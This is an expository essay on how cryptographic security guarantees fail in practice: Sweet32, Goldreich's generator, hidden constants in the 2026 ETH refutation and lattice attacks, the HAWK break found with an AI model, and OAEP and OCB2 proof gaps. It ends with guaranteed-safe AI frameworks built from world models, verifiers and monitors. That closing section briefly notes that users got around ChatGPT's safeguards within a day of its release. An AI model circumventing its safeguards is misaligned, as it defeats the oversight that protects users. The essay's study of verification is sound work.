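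A document from the standards body ISO advised that a cipher with n-bit blocks would be safe as long as nobody encrypted more than 2^(n/2) blocks under one key. Bhargavan and Leurent call this incorrect, because the chance that at least two encrypted blocks match is already about 0.39 at that limit, which is where the guarantee runs out.

They then exploited the weakness to recover a 16-byte login cookie, which lets an attacker impersonate the user, from a web connection using 3DES after 30.5 hours and 610 GB of traffic. They also recovered a login token of the same length from an OpenVPN tunnel after 18.6 hours and 705 GB. They had predicted about 785 GB for each attack, taking 38 and 19 hours respectively, so their arithmetic gave a good estimate of the traffic and time needed. They estimated that the attack affected most OpenVPN connections and about 0.6% of secure connections to popular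 websites. Changing keys every hour would have lengthened the OpenVPN attack to about 32 days but not prevented it, because each key would still have come close to the limit.

Wong (2016), in *About Sweet32*, could not imagine the attack being practical in real settings, at least against TLS, although he thought faster connections might change this. The attacker does have to keep one connection busy for more than a day, and the demonstrations took place in a laboratory. This is a reasonable argument about how urgently people needed to act, but beyond 32 GiB, users were relying on the attack being inconvenient rather than on the proof.

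Software makers responded once the attack had been demonstrated. OpenVPN told users that it affected the default cipher, introduced a warning against 64-bit ciphers, and planned a default limit of 64 MB per key. OpenSSL moved 3DES out of its high-security list, and Mozilla added data limits for all ciphers. NIST planned to limit 3DES to 2^20 blocks per key and ban its use in TLS. The expected number of matches per key is about one in half a million at OpenVPN's limit and one in 34 million at NIST's. Browser makers were reluctant to drop 3DES because that would have broken about 1% of connections.

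### Goldreich's generator and undetectable watermarks

People proposed applications for some schemes before anyone had worked out concrete numbers for their security. In 2000 Oded Goldreich suggested an extremely simple function as a candidate one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to invert. A later version serves as a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. In the most studied form, each output bit depends on only five bits of the seed: the generator adds three of them to the product of the other two and keeps the remainder after division by 2. Because each output bit takes little computation and can be computed separately, theorists have used the generator in designs for computing on secret data and for hiding how a program works.

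No proof reduces the security of Goldreich's pseudorandom generator to a standard hard problem. Theorists had proved that several large classes of attack fail against it as the seed length n grows, provided the output is not too long. In *On the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (2018), Couteau, Dupin and colleagues observed that all the earlier work they knew of was asymptotic and did not indicate which sizes would give a particular number of bits of security. They also found that one class of attack that the theorems rule out asymptotically still matters at particular sizes.

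They estimated the cost of the attacks they could find and proposed eight sets of sizes as challenges, four for 80 bits of security and four for 128. By their estimates, each set had a margin of 10 to 12 bits. Three years later, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generator*, broke the security claims for all eight. The smallest and largest sets for each target show how far the estimates fell:

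| Target | Seed (bits) | Output (bits) | Attack cost, 2018 estimate | Attack cost, 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 512 | about 1,080 | 2^91 | 2^52 |
| 80 bits | 4,096 | about 82,500 | 2^91 | 2^58 |
| 128 bits | 512 | about 690 | 2^140 | 2^68 |
| 128 bits | 4,096 | about 47,600 | 2^140 | 2^78 |

None of the parameter sets meant to provide 128 bits of security provides even 80. If the output has n^s bits, the 2018 attack takes about 2^(n^(2−s)/2) steps, ignoring smaller factors, and the first of the two 2021 attacks takes about 2^(n^(2−s)/4). Asymptotic notation gives both as 2^O(n^(2−s)), so it doesn't show that the exponent has halved.

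Yang and colleagues proposed new sizes and recommended a more complex function for users who need both long output and high security. The generator was already unattractive in practice because it needs large seeds, and they expect their attacks to make it even less attractive. They think it remains as important for theory as before, since no attack they report runs in polynomial time when the output is short enough. Theorists still study the wider family of functions, for example in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025).

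A similar problem arose in watermarks for AI-generated text, hidden signals that let someone with a key recognise a model's output. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, constructed a watermark that survives a constant rate of random changes to the text. They proved that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell watermarked text from the model's ordinary output, assuming certain problems about noisy equations are hard. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found that the guarantees of the only known practical version fail at every size feasible in practice, and that the watermarks fall short of 128-bit security even after repairs.

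### Three causes

The multi-user protocols failed because designers chose key sizes without using the proof. The reduction included the factor N, and adding log₂ N bits to each key would have restored the intended security. The designers who chose sizes for Goldreich's generator couldn't use the proofs, because theorems about large n gave them no way to calculate a size. They instead estimated sizes from the best attacks they knew, and those estimates held for three years.

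Ajtai and Dwork's proof required sizes that nobody could use. A calculation like the one above would have shown this in 1997. It would not have made the system practical, but prospective users would have known to treat the theorem as a reason to look for better lattice systems, as cryptographers later did.

With 64-bit block ciphers, the proof gave a usable limit on how much data to encrypt under one key, but people exceeded it. The bound had been available for nearly two decades when Sweet32 appeared, and it was accurate to within a factor of about two, so a tighter theorem would have changed almost nothing. The software needed a counter to trigger a key change well before 2^32 blocks, and most developers added one only after someone had stolen a cookie in a demonstration.

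## What can hidden constants do to a theorem's practical meaning?

The attacks in the previous section ran on real computers or came close. Other attacks exist only as theorems stated in asymptotic notation, which leaves out the constants that determine whether anyone could carry them out. A method takes O(n²) steps if it takes at most some constant times n² steps once n is large enough. The theorem is the same whether that constant is 3 or has a billion digits. A constant can also be hidden in an exponent, where it matters much more. In autumn 2026, AI systems found two theoretically important algorithms that are useless at any input size people can handle.

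### Galactic algorithms

*Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) defines a galactic algorithm as one with wonderful asymptotic behaviour that nobody uses to compute anything. Lipton credits the name to the theorist Ken Regan.

One of Lipton's examples is Volker Strassen's method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n^2.81 steps, while the schoolbook method takes about n³. If each step of Strassen's method takes C times as long, the two methods take equal time when C·n^2.81 = n³, or n ≈ C^5.2. This crossover point is n ≈ 37 when C is 2 and n ≈ 155,000 when C is 10.

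Readers of Lipton's post argued about this. Michael Mitzenmacher, whose students program the method every year, objected that it is faster than the schoolbook method once matrices have a few dozen rows. Another reader replied that modern processors can run a well-written schoolbook method ten times faster, which moves the crossover point to 155,201 rows. Mitzenmacher accepted that this might be true of highly tuned code, but still wouldn't call the method galactic. The hidden constant therefore depends on the hardware and the quality of the program used for comparison, as well as on the algorithm.

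Some hidden constants clearly make a polynomial-time guarantee useless in practice. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a large class of questions about networks can be answered in polynomial time, but with enormous constants. Lipton quotes the computer scientist David Johnson's remark that, for any network that fits in the known universe, an algorithm taking n^70 steps would be preferable to a constant-time one whose constant came from Robertson and Seymour.

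Lipton does not mean "galactic" as an insult, because such an algorithm may contain a technique that works elsewhere, become practical after improvements or changes in hardware, or show that a conjecture was wrong. It can also be hard to predict which algorithms will stay galactic. One reader nominated Craig Gentry's method for computing on encrypted data as a galactic algorithm, and the cryptographer Jonathan Katz pointed out that someone had already implemented it.

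### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value. Exhaustive search tries all 2^n assignments. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). The constant can be much smaller than 1, so the hypothesis allows algorithms much faster than exhaustive search, as long as their running time stays exponential in n.

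A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each clause has k variables. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). Exhaustive search would then become nearly the best possible method as clauses get longer.

OpenAI refuted both in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of its algorithm for n variables and m clauses as

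(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n / √(log n)).

This holds for every fixed k, and the algorithm also counts the solutions. The exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √(log n), a factor that shrinks to zero as n grows and so eventually falls below any positive constant c. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, which implies ETH. Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day. The abstract of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the running time only as 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for anything that becomes a vanishing fraction of n.

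Researchers had derived many other results from these hypotheses. ETH implies that finding the largest clique in a network of n points (a group in which every point is linked to every other) takes exponential time. SETH implies that no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two texts (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) in much less than quadratic time. These theorems are still correct, but because their premises are false, they no longer support their conclusions, although edit distance may still need quadratic time.

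None of this makes any actual 3-SAT problem easier. A formula with 2^100 variables, about 10^30, would be far too large for any computer to store. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore constants, log n is 100, its square root is 10, and log log n is about 6.6, so the factor multiplying n is about 0.66. Even at this size, the exponent is only about a third smaller than for exhaustive search. Between 16 and 65,536 variables, the same calculation gives a factor above 1, which means a longer running time than exhaustive search.

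A hidden constant C in front of the factor moves the crossover point a long way, because √(log n) grows so slowly. If we ignore the polynomial term, the running time falls below 2^n at these sizes:

| Hidden constant C | Variables needed to beat 2^n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2^16 (65,536) |
| 2 | 2^256 |
| 4 | about 2^1,900 |
| 10 | about 2^20,500 |
| 21.3 | about 2^131,000 |

Here, a constant of 21 raises the crossover point from a formula that fits on a laptop to one whose number of variables has about 39,000 digits, even though programmers would normally consider a constant that small harmless.

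OpenAI's paper does not state the formula size at which its algorithm starts to differ from exhaustive search, but Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated it from the paper's parameter choices. The paper's main algorithm tries every assignment, and so gives no speed-up, unless the formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables, a number with about three billion digits. An appendix gives a better version, which achieves the running time above, but it does the same for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Szeider also published a short program that reproduces both thresholds in exact arithmetic.

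*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives a threshold of 10^10000 variables, or about 2^33,000, for Anthropic's algorithm. This figure comes from a news article and is less reliable than Szeider's.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof, and according to Computational Complexity, both aimed for simplicity rather than the best bounds. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another, 18 pages long. Cook (2026) describes it in *An elementary refutation of ETH* without mentioning any size at which the algorithm would beat exhaustive search. Szeider's thresholds apply only to OpenAI's two algorithms, and a different construction could have a lower threshold. But a shorter proof, though easier to check and teach, doesn't necessarily give a faster algorithm.

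In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) uses the episode to criticise complexity theory as the best example of a field that kept solving mathematical puzzles after forgetting the practical problem behind them. In 1965, Jack Edmonds wanted a way to describe a fast algorithm and started from the dictionary definition of "efficient" as adequate in operation or performance. OpenAI's algorithm isn't efficient at all by that standard.

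The criticism applies at least as well to ETH itself. If ETH had been true with c equal to one billionth, the lower bound for a formula with a million variables would have been 2^0.001, or about one step. ETH therefore never implied that any particular formula was hard, and anyone who cited it as a reason not to look for a fast method for formulas of practical size was assuming more than ETH.

The refutation still matters to people who used ETH as a premise, because that premise is false. Its technique has also been used elsewhere. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice results, mentions new attacks on some lattice systems that use OpenAI's refutation and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. This kind of reuse is the first benefit Lipton described, although these attacks are also asymptotic.

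### A quantum attack on structured lattices

In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack that was more worrying because it concerns systems people already use. Many practical lattice systems use module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes keys shorter and computations faster. A module lattice consists of k components of the same kind, each of size n, where k is called the rank and n the degree. Two NIST standards rely on module lattices: ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it.

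Anthropic's algorithm runs on a quantum computer. CIRG gives its running time, ignoring polynomial factors, as

n^(poly(k)·log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If k is fixed, this is n^O(log n), which theorists call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n.

Both standards use n = 256. Reading n^O(log n) as n^(log n) gives 256^8 = 2^64 steps, few enough to be alarming if large quantum computers existed. But CIRG estimated that attacking the smallest versions of the standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, under assumptions that favour the attacker. That is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need, and those are already far out of reach.

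Part of the difference comes from the constant hidden in O(log n). A constant factor in front of the running time adds a small amount to its base-2 logarithm, but a constant C in the exponent multiplies that logarithm. A modest C can therefore put a feasible attack far beyond practical reach. At n = 256, n^(C·log n) is 2^(64C), which is 2^128 if C is 2 and 2^1024 if C is 16.

Some of that constant comes from the rank k. Fixing the rank lets a theorist treat poly(k) as a constant and leave it out, but a real system has a particular rank, which adds to the attacker's work. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, whereas the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA kept n at 256 and increased k to get more security.

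To see how much this matters, suppose that poly(k) were k⁴. (This polynomial is made up, and the real one may be quite different.) The attack would then cost:

| Degree n | Rank k | Total size nk | Cost of the attack if poly(k) = k⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 512 | 2^1,024 |
| 512 | 2 | 1,024 | 2^1,296 |
| 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 2^16,384 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 | 2^1,600 |
| 256 | 8 | 2,048 | 2^262,144 |

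Doubling the total size by increasing the degree adds 272 bits to the attack's difficulty, while doubling it by increasing the rank adds more than 15,000 bits. Someone who recorded only the total size would think the two larger systems were equally strong.

The theorem would be bad news for a designer who planned to strengthen a system by raising n, because security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. If the designer raises k instead, the bound is exponential in a polynomial of k, so it grows at least as fast as the running time of older attacks, which is exponential in the total size. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect diminishing returns from raising k.

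An asymptotic statement about a system with two sizes therefore depends on which size goes to infinity. ML-KEM, like DES, has only a few fixed versions, so nothing in the standard goes to infinity. Theorists have to embed it in an infinite family of systems before they can apply the theorem, and the obvious family for a theorist to choose differed from the one engineers had chosen.

Ryan adds that an attack's success also depends strongly on other quantities the headline formula omits, such as the size of the random errors. NIST's lattice schemes, including FN-DSA, use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, all of which Ryan considers much too small for the new algorithm to offer any advantage.

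### An impractical attack as evidence

Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that nobody could still consider the structured problems hard for quantum computers, although the constants seemed bad enough to make the attack impractical. After the release, he added an update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), saying that the most important new information was that the cost is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The effect on actual encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part. The paper's title had mentioned only "small rank", and readers needed the full formula to see how much that condition mattered.

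Everyone who assessed the result agreed that it breaks nothing today, but they drew different conclusions about the future. In a Reuters report that Tsai also quotes, Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon. Ryan answers "Not yet" when asked whether the result breaks the standards, and advises people who already use them to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the attack.

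NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it urged organisations to adopt them much faster. These positions are consistent because the older systems the standards would replace, such as RSA, are far more exposed to quantum computers. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work. AI companies have also privately told the US government about weaknesses in some deployed cryptography, and NIST's statement doesn't address those.

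Anthropic's lowered confidence is compatible with NIST's continued confidence if one is about the coming decades and the other is about the standards as they are now. Neither gives a number, so it is hard to tell how far they disagree.

An impractical attack is still worth taking seriously. Aaronson notes that researchers very often improve constants, and this can happen quickly. The exponent in the attacks on Goldreich's generator halved in three years. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers is the main argument for replacing RSA, though in 2010 Lipton still counted it as galactic "right now" because no quantum computer could run it. The new lattice attack is further from being practical, since it needs both a large quantum computer and an enormous reduction in the number of operations.

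A huge improvement to an attack could also make no practical difference. Reducing the attack on ML-KEM-512 from 2^1000 operations to 2^300 would be a major theoretical advance, but older attacks would still need fewer operations. CIRG therefore leaves open whether the expected improvements will make any practical system easier to break. However, its estimate of more than 2^1000 operations is for one particular algorithm, and there is no proof that a related algorithm would need nearly as many. Nobody knows whether a better method exists, but if someone finds one, the high estimate for this algorithm will no longer protect users.

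CIRG's recommendations are sensible under this uncertainty because most of them cost little. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems, since delay would leave them relying on systems that a quantum computer could break much more easily. It also suggests choosing the highest security level an application can support, which for these standards means a higher rank. Organisations can combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both, and design their software so that schemes can be replaced quickly.

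How much a future attack matters today also depends on what a system protects. Someone can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a better attack and a suitable computer exist, so a medical record that must stay secret for 40 years needs a scheme that will resist attack for that long. A signature used to log in to a website only has to resist forgery until the site has checked it. Ryan gives the threat of later decryption as the reason ML-KEM has spread faster than the signature standards.

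## Can a guarantee with explicit numbers still fail?

Explicit numbers avoid hidden constants, but they are only as reliable as the argument used to derive them. Bernstein and Lange divide the usual argument for a concrete guarantee into a definition, a theorem and a conjecture. The definition fixes what counts as breaking a scheme with given resources. The theorem bounds the risk to a complicated scheme in terms of the risk to a simpler one, and the conjecture states how hard the simpler one is to break. This division lets codebreakers concentrate on AES instead of studying hundreds of protocols that use it. But a mistake in any part can invalidate the final number, and researchers have found mistakes in all three.

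### A wrong estimate of hardness

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that its designers submitted to NIST in June 2023 as a candidate for a new standard. It was fast, and its keys and signatures were small. By May 2026 it was the only lattice scheme among the nine remaining candidates. The designers had chosen its sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attack would take, measured in logic gates, the elementary operations of a computer circuit.

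In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find a much better attack. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the new costs for the two main versions, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the cost for a smaller one:

| Version | Earlier estimate | Estimate with the new attack |
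|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 |

Nobody can perform 2^108 operations, so the two larger versions still can't be broken in practice. HAWK-256 is only a practice target for codebreakers, and Straznickas and Weis recovered its secret keys in a few hours on a single server.

The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the announcement. They explain in a notice on the Hawk website that simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make the scheme uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal. A public key and a signature total 1,579 bytes in HAWK-512 and 3,661 bytes in HAWK-1024. Anyone who wanted the 150 bits of security that HAWK-512 had seemed to offer would now need HAWK-1024. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), who work for a security company, say in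 an account of the discussion on NIST's forum that HAWK-1024 is about as big as the smallest version of ML-DSA, which is already a standard.

The original estimate reasonably summarized the known attacks. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, and NIST's reviewers had written that earlier techniques for the underlying problem "currently appear inapplicable". But Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry of HAWK's lattice could halve its bits of security, although nobody knew how to find one. Mythos found one in about 60 hours of work, which cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert on lattices.

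HAWK's proof against forgery relied on a different assumption, which had already failed. Van Gent and Pulles report that Luo and colleagues broke it in 2024 and that HAWK's designers then amended the assumption's definition.

Anthropic also used Mythos to look for attacks on AES. The best result speeds up an attack by a factor of 200 to 800, but only on a weakened version of AES with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. The attacker would still need to have 2^105 chosen messages encrypted, which is impractical, and the attack does not apply to full AES. The 128-bit figure for AES is the same kind of estimate as the 150-bit figure for HAWK-512, but cryptographers have studied AES for about 25 years, and the two numbers do not reflect how much more AES has been tested.

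### Proofs with gaps

In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a method for turning functions such as RSA into encryption schemes. They wanted it to resist adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which an attacker who has intercepted one ciphertext can get any other ciphertext decrypted. RSA-OAEP became the industry-wide standard for RSA encryption, perhaps partly because people believed it had a security proof.

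In 2001 Shoup pointed out in *OAEP Reconsidered* that nobody had published a complete proof. As in the proof for full-domain-hash signatures, the solver has to answer the attacker's requests without the secret key. It answers decryption requests by searching a list of every input anyone has given to the hash functions. In the published argument, this list includes the inputs used to make the target ciphertext. The attacker does not have those inputs, and a solver that has them already has the answer it was trying to get from the attacker, so the reduction achieves nothing.

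Shoup also proved that no black-box reduction can close this gap for OAEP in general. This did not lead to an attack on RSA-OAEP. Shoup sketched a new proof for RSA with public exponent 3, and Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, who had seen an earlier version of his work, found one for any exponent in *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2000). The new proofs use special properties of RSA, so in Shoup's words the standard was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

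The strength of the repaired theorem's guarantee depends on the exponent. Shoup's reduction for exponent 3 is fairly tight, so its guarantee for 1,024-bit RSA is much more meaningful than the original reduction would have given even if correct. But it does not cover the popular exponent 65,537. Shoup also proposed a modified scheme, OAEP+, which has a complete proof and runs about as fast. He considers its general reduction too inefficient to guarantee anything meaningful for 1,024-bit RSA. The reduction by Fujisaki and colleagues, which does cover 65,537, is even less efficient.

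Rogaway designed OCB2 in 2004 to encrypt and authenticate messages with a block cipher, and proved an explicit bound on an attacker's chance of success. An ISO standard included it in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu were re-examining the proof for educational purposes when they noticed what looked like a small flaw. They believed the design was secure and tried several times to repair the proof, but instead found a way to forge messages. Within three weeks, two other researchers had extended the attack to read encrypted messages.

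Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, combined these results. Their practical attacks can forge authentication for messages of the attacker's choice and recover complete plaintexts, although recovering plaintexts requires the attacker to interfere with the communication. The attacks work because of a mismatch between two parts that each looked correct. One component of OCB2 is secure only if the surrounding scheme obeys certain technical restrictions, and OCB2 does not always obey them. The related methods OCB1 and OCB3 do not have this flaw, and Inoue and colleagues proposed repairs to OCB2 with new proofs.

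In January 2019 the standard's committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that people should stop using OCB2. The next edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2020), omits it. The proof, by one of the founders of the concrete approach, had been accepted for 14 years. The number in a bound does not show whether the proof behind it is correct, though its specificity can make the bound look more trustworthy than an asymptotic claim.

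HAWK is a recent example of the same problem. Its specification claimed additional properties, known as BUFF, that concern attackers who can register public keys they made themselves. Dao (2026) refuted this claim in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*. HAWK's verification program barely checks whether a key is valid, and the proofs overlooked one case and relied on unstated assumptions.

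### What the model leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only attackers who stay within its model. For example, the valid part of the original argument for OAEP, a widely used scheme, covers a lunchtime attack, in which the attacker can have messages decrypted for a while (as if the owner had gone to lunch) but loses this ability before receiving the target ciphertext.

Real attackers may work in the opposite order, first intercepting an encrypted message to a server, then sending the server altered versions of it and watching how it responds. Shoup writes that security against lunchtime attacks is therefore not enough for many applications. A proof in that model can give explicit values for ε and t and still not cover the attacker the server's operator is worried about.

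A model can also leave out what an attacker sees. In the usual games, the adversary submits inputs and receives outputs, but a real attacker can also measure a device's response time, power use and radio emissions, which are called side channels. HAWK uses secret random numbers to sign a message, and the program that draws them can leak information through side channels. In *HAWK with Hint*, Chi, Lee and Lee (2026) studied attackers who learn these numbers in full or only whether they are positive or negative, sometimes with errors. Their algorithms combine such hints with public information to recover the secret key in polynomial time.

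Neither the earlier estimate of 2^150 gates nor the later one of 2^108 applies to such an attacker, since both describe how hard it is to compute the secret key from the public key alone. Engineers can reduce leakage with careful programming or shielding, but someone has to measure how well this works on the actual device, because it cannot be derived from the hardness of a lattice problem.

### Attacks that exist but that nobody can find

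A definition can also cover too many attackers, rather than too few. A hash function has more possible inputs than outputs, so some pair of inputs, called a collision, must have the same output. Many protocols are safe only if nobody can produce a collision. However, there is a very short program that prints one immediately, because the two inputs can be written into it, even though nobody knows what those inputs are. If "secure" means that no fast program finds a collision, then no such hash function is secure.

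Bernstein and Lange found that this problem extends well beyond hash functions. The elliptic curve P-256, a NIST standard, is supposed to offer 128 bits of security. But there is a program, containing a table of roughly 2^85 entries, that breaks any P-256 key in about 2^86 steps with a considerable chance of success. Computing the table would take about 2^170 steps, far more than the 2^128 steps of an ordinary attack. The standard definition counts only the program's running time, so it gives P-256 a security level of about 86 bits.

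A similar program would find an AES-128 key in roughly 2^85 steps. An adversary limited to 2^100 AES computations can therefore achieve an advantage close to 1 against the cipher. That advantage is the first term in the CBC-MAC bound, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem is correct, but people combined it with a plausible-looking conjecture about AES that is false.

Cryptographers call this the problem of non-uniformity. A non-uniform attack can use a different program, with different information built into it, for each key length or each individual scheme, and the computation needed to obtain that information is not counted. Bernstein and Lange stress that these attacks pose no danger to users, because carrying them out would take more computation than the ordinary attacks. They object that the definition fails to measure what it is supposed to measure. The error also varies between schemes.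 Leaving out precomputation reduces the exponent of the best attack by a factor of 1.5 for elliptic curves but only 1.16 for RSA, so the standard definition distorts comparisons between the two.

Requiring a single algorithm to work for an infinite family of schemes would exclude most of this built-in information. Bernstein and Lange advise against this requirement because it gives up on defining the strength of AES itself, the problem that led Bellare and Rogaway to the concrete approach. Bernstein and Lange recommend two other changes.

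One change is to measure an attack by the area of the computer chip multiplied by the running time. An enormous table needs an enormous chip, which could instead run many ordinary attacks in parallel. By this measure, the table gives almost no advantage against P-256, or against AES when the attack has a high chance of success. The other change is to make the definition depend on whether anyone can construct the attack. They expect most existing theorems, though perhaps not all, to still hold after these changes, with different numbers.

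Rogaway (2006) had already proposed a different solution in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, before Bernstein and Lange published their criticism. He suggests that a theorem about a protocol should include an explicit reduction. The theorem gives a procedure for turning any attack on the protocol into a collision, instead of assuming that no program can find a collision. Anyone who had such an attack could run the procedure and publish the collision. If nobody knows a collision or an efficient way to find one, that is evidence that nobody knows an efficient attack on the protocol either.

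This requirement excludes some proofs. In 2012 Koblitz and Menezes objected to Bellare's proof for a method related to HMAC. The proof showed that if a fast attack on the method exists, so does a fast attack on the underlying hash function, but it gave no fast way to derive the second attack from the first. Attackers might therefore find a practical attack on the method while an equally fast attack on the hash function remained unknown.

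Rogaway's solution is appealing because it matches how people judge hash functions, and it still allows explicit numbers for what the reduction loses. But it does not assign a probability to the final claim that a protocol is safe, because that claim depends on what people know, which can change suddenly.

### What machine-checked proofs can confirm

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions by fixed rules. Zanella Béguelin and colleagues used one to confirm the proofs for full-domain-hash signatures. A checker would also have caught the errors in this section's proofs. It would have rejected the proof for OAEP because a step was missing, and it would have accepted a proof for OCB2 only if that proof showed that OCB2 obeys its component's restrictions. For HAWK's additional properties, the theorem would have had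 to state the missing assumptions, and readers could then have compared them with what the program does.

Demand for this kind of checking has grown because AI systems can produce results faster than people can verify them. Mythos took a week to find its attack on weakened AES, but according to Anthropic, two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team reports that after the HAWK announcement, participants in NIST's forum called for AI-assisted attacks to come with machine-checkable proofs or demonstrations on small versions.

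But a checker cannot confirm the assumptions. Suppose a machine-checked theorem had stated that forging a HAWK-512 signature takes at least 2^140 operations if recovering a key takes 2^150. The theorem would still be valid today, but it would no longer guarantee anything because its condition is false. A checker also cannot detect that the model omits a device's power consumption, since a formal proof contains only what its author included.

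The formal statement may also mean something different from what readers think. A proof checker would accept a correct proof that used the standard definition of security, even though that definition counts attacks that nobody can find. Likewise, a reader might have thought the refutation of ETH was about 3-SAT problems of practical size before Szeider's calculation showed otherwise. People have to check the definitions and the final statement themselves, which is usually less work than checking the whole proof but requires knowing how people will use the system.

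A guarantee's assumptions also have to be tested, and explicit numbers help with this. The new attack on HAWK disproved the estimate that an attack would need 2^150 gates, but it would not have disproved an asymptotic claim that every attack takes exponential time, because the new attack does too. HAWK had a small version with its own estimate, so Straznickas and Weis could demonstrate their attack by running it, much as the Sweet32 researchers compared the traffic they needed with their prediction. The designers could then work out that the scheme would not be worth using at larger sizes.

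A guarantee with explicit numbers can be tested, but it can still be false. A test can refute an estimate, but a failed attack shows only that one attempt did not work. HAWK's estimates survived three years of attempts by human experts before 60 hours of a new kind of attempt refuted them.

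## What do guaranteed-safe AI programmes promise, and in what numbers?

Guaranteeing that an AI system is safe requires predicting what will happen when it acts among people, machines and institutions, and then proving something about that prediction, whereas HAWK's designers had to estimate the difficulty of one mathematical problem. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) grouped several proposals for doing this under the name guaranteed-safe AI. They argue that AI systems whose failures could be catastrophic should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone can't show that they do. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

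### World model, safety specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that others can audit.

In the formal definition, a policy π is the rule the system uses to choose each action from its observations so far. For every state of the world and every action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. (One distribution is enough for a dice roll, but designers often can't put a probability on what a person will do.) The specification ψ turns a policy and a world model into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier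 calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range. Dalrymple and colleagues would like society to choose the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe roads, weather, and the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians. The specification could be a set of driving rules ranked by priority. The verifier would have to show that the car's controller has at most some small probability of breaking the most important rules. The car would also need a monitor to detect when conditions depart from the model, and a backup controller to bring it to a safe stop, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

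Experts would take far too long to write such proofs by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to search for them. A proof checker can then confirm the result, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI that found it. But people still have to judge the world model and the specification.

### Which verifiers give numbers

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much safety each would provide if someone built it successfully:

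| Level | What the verifier provides | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | None |
| 1–5 | Tests, from improvised ones to automated searches that also use the system's internal states | None beyond the tests |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | Asymptotic |
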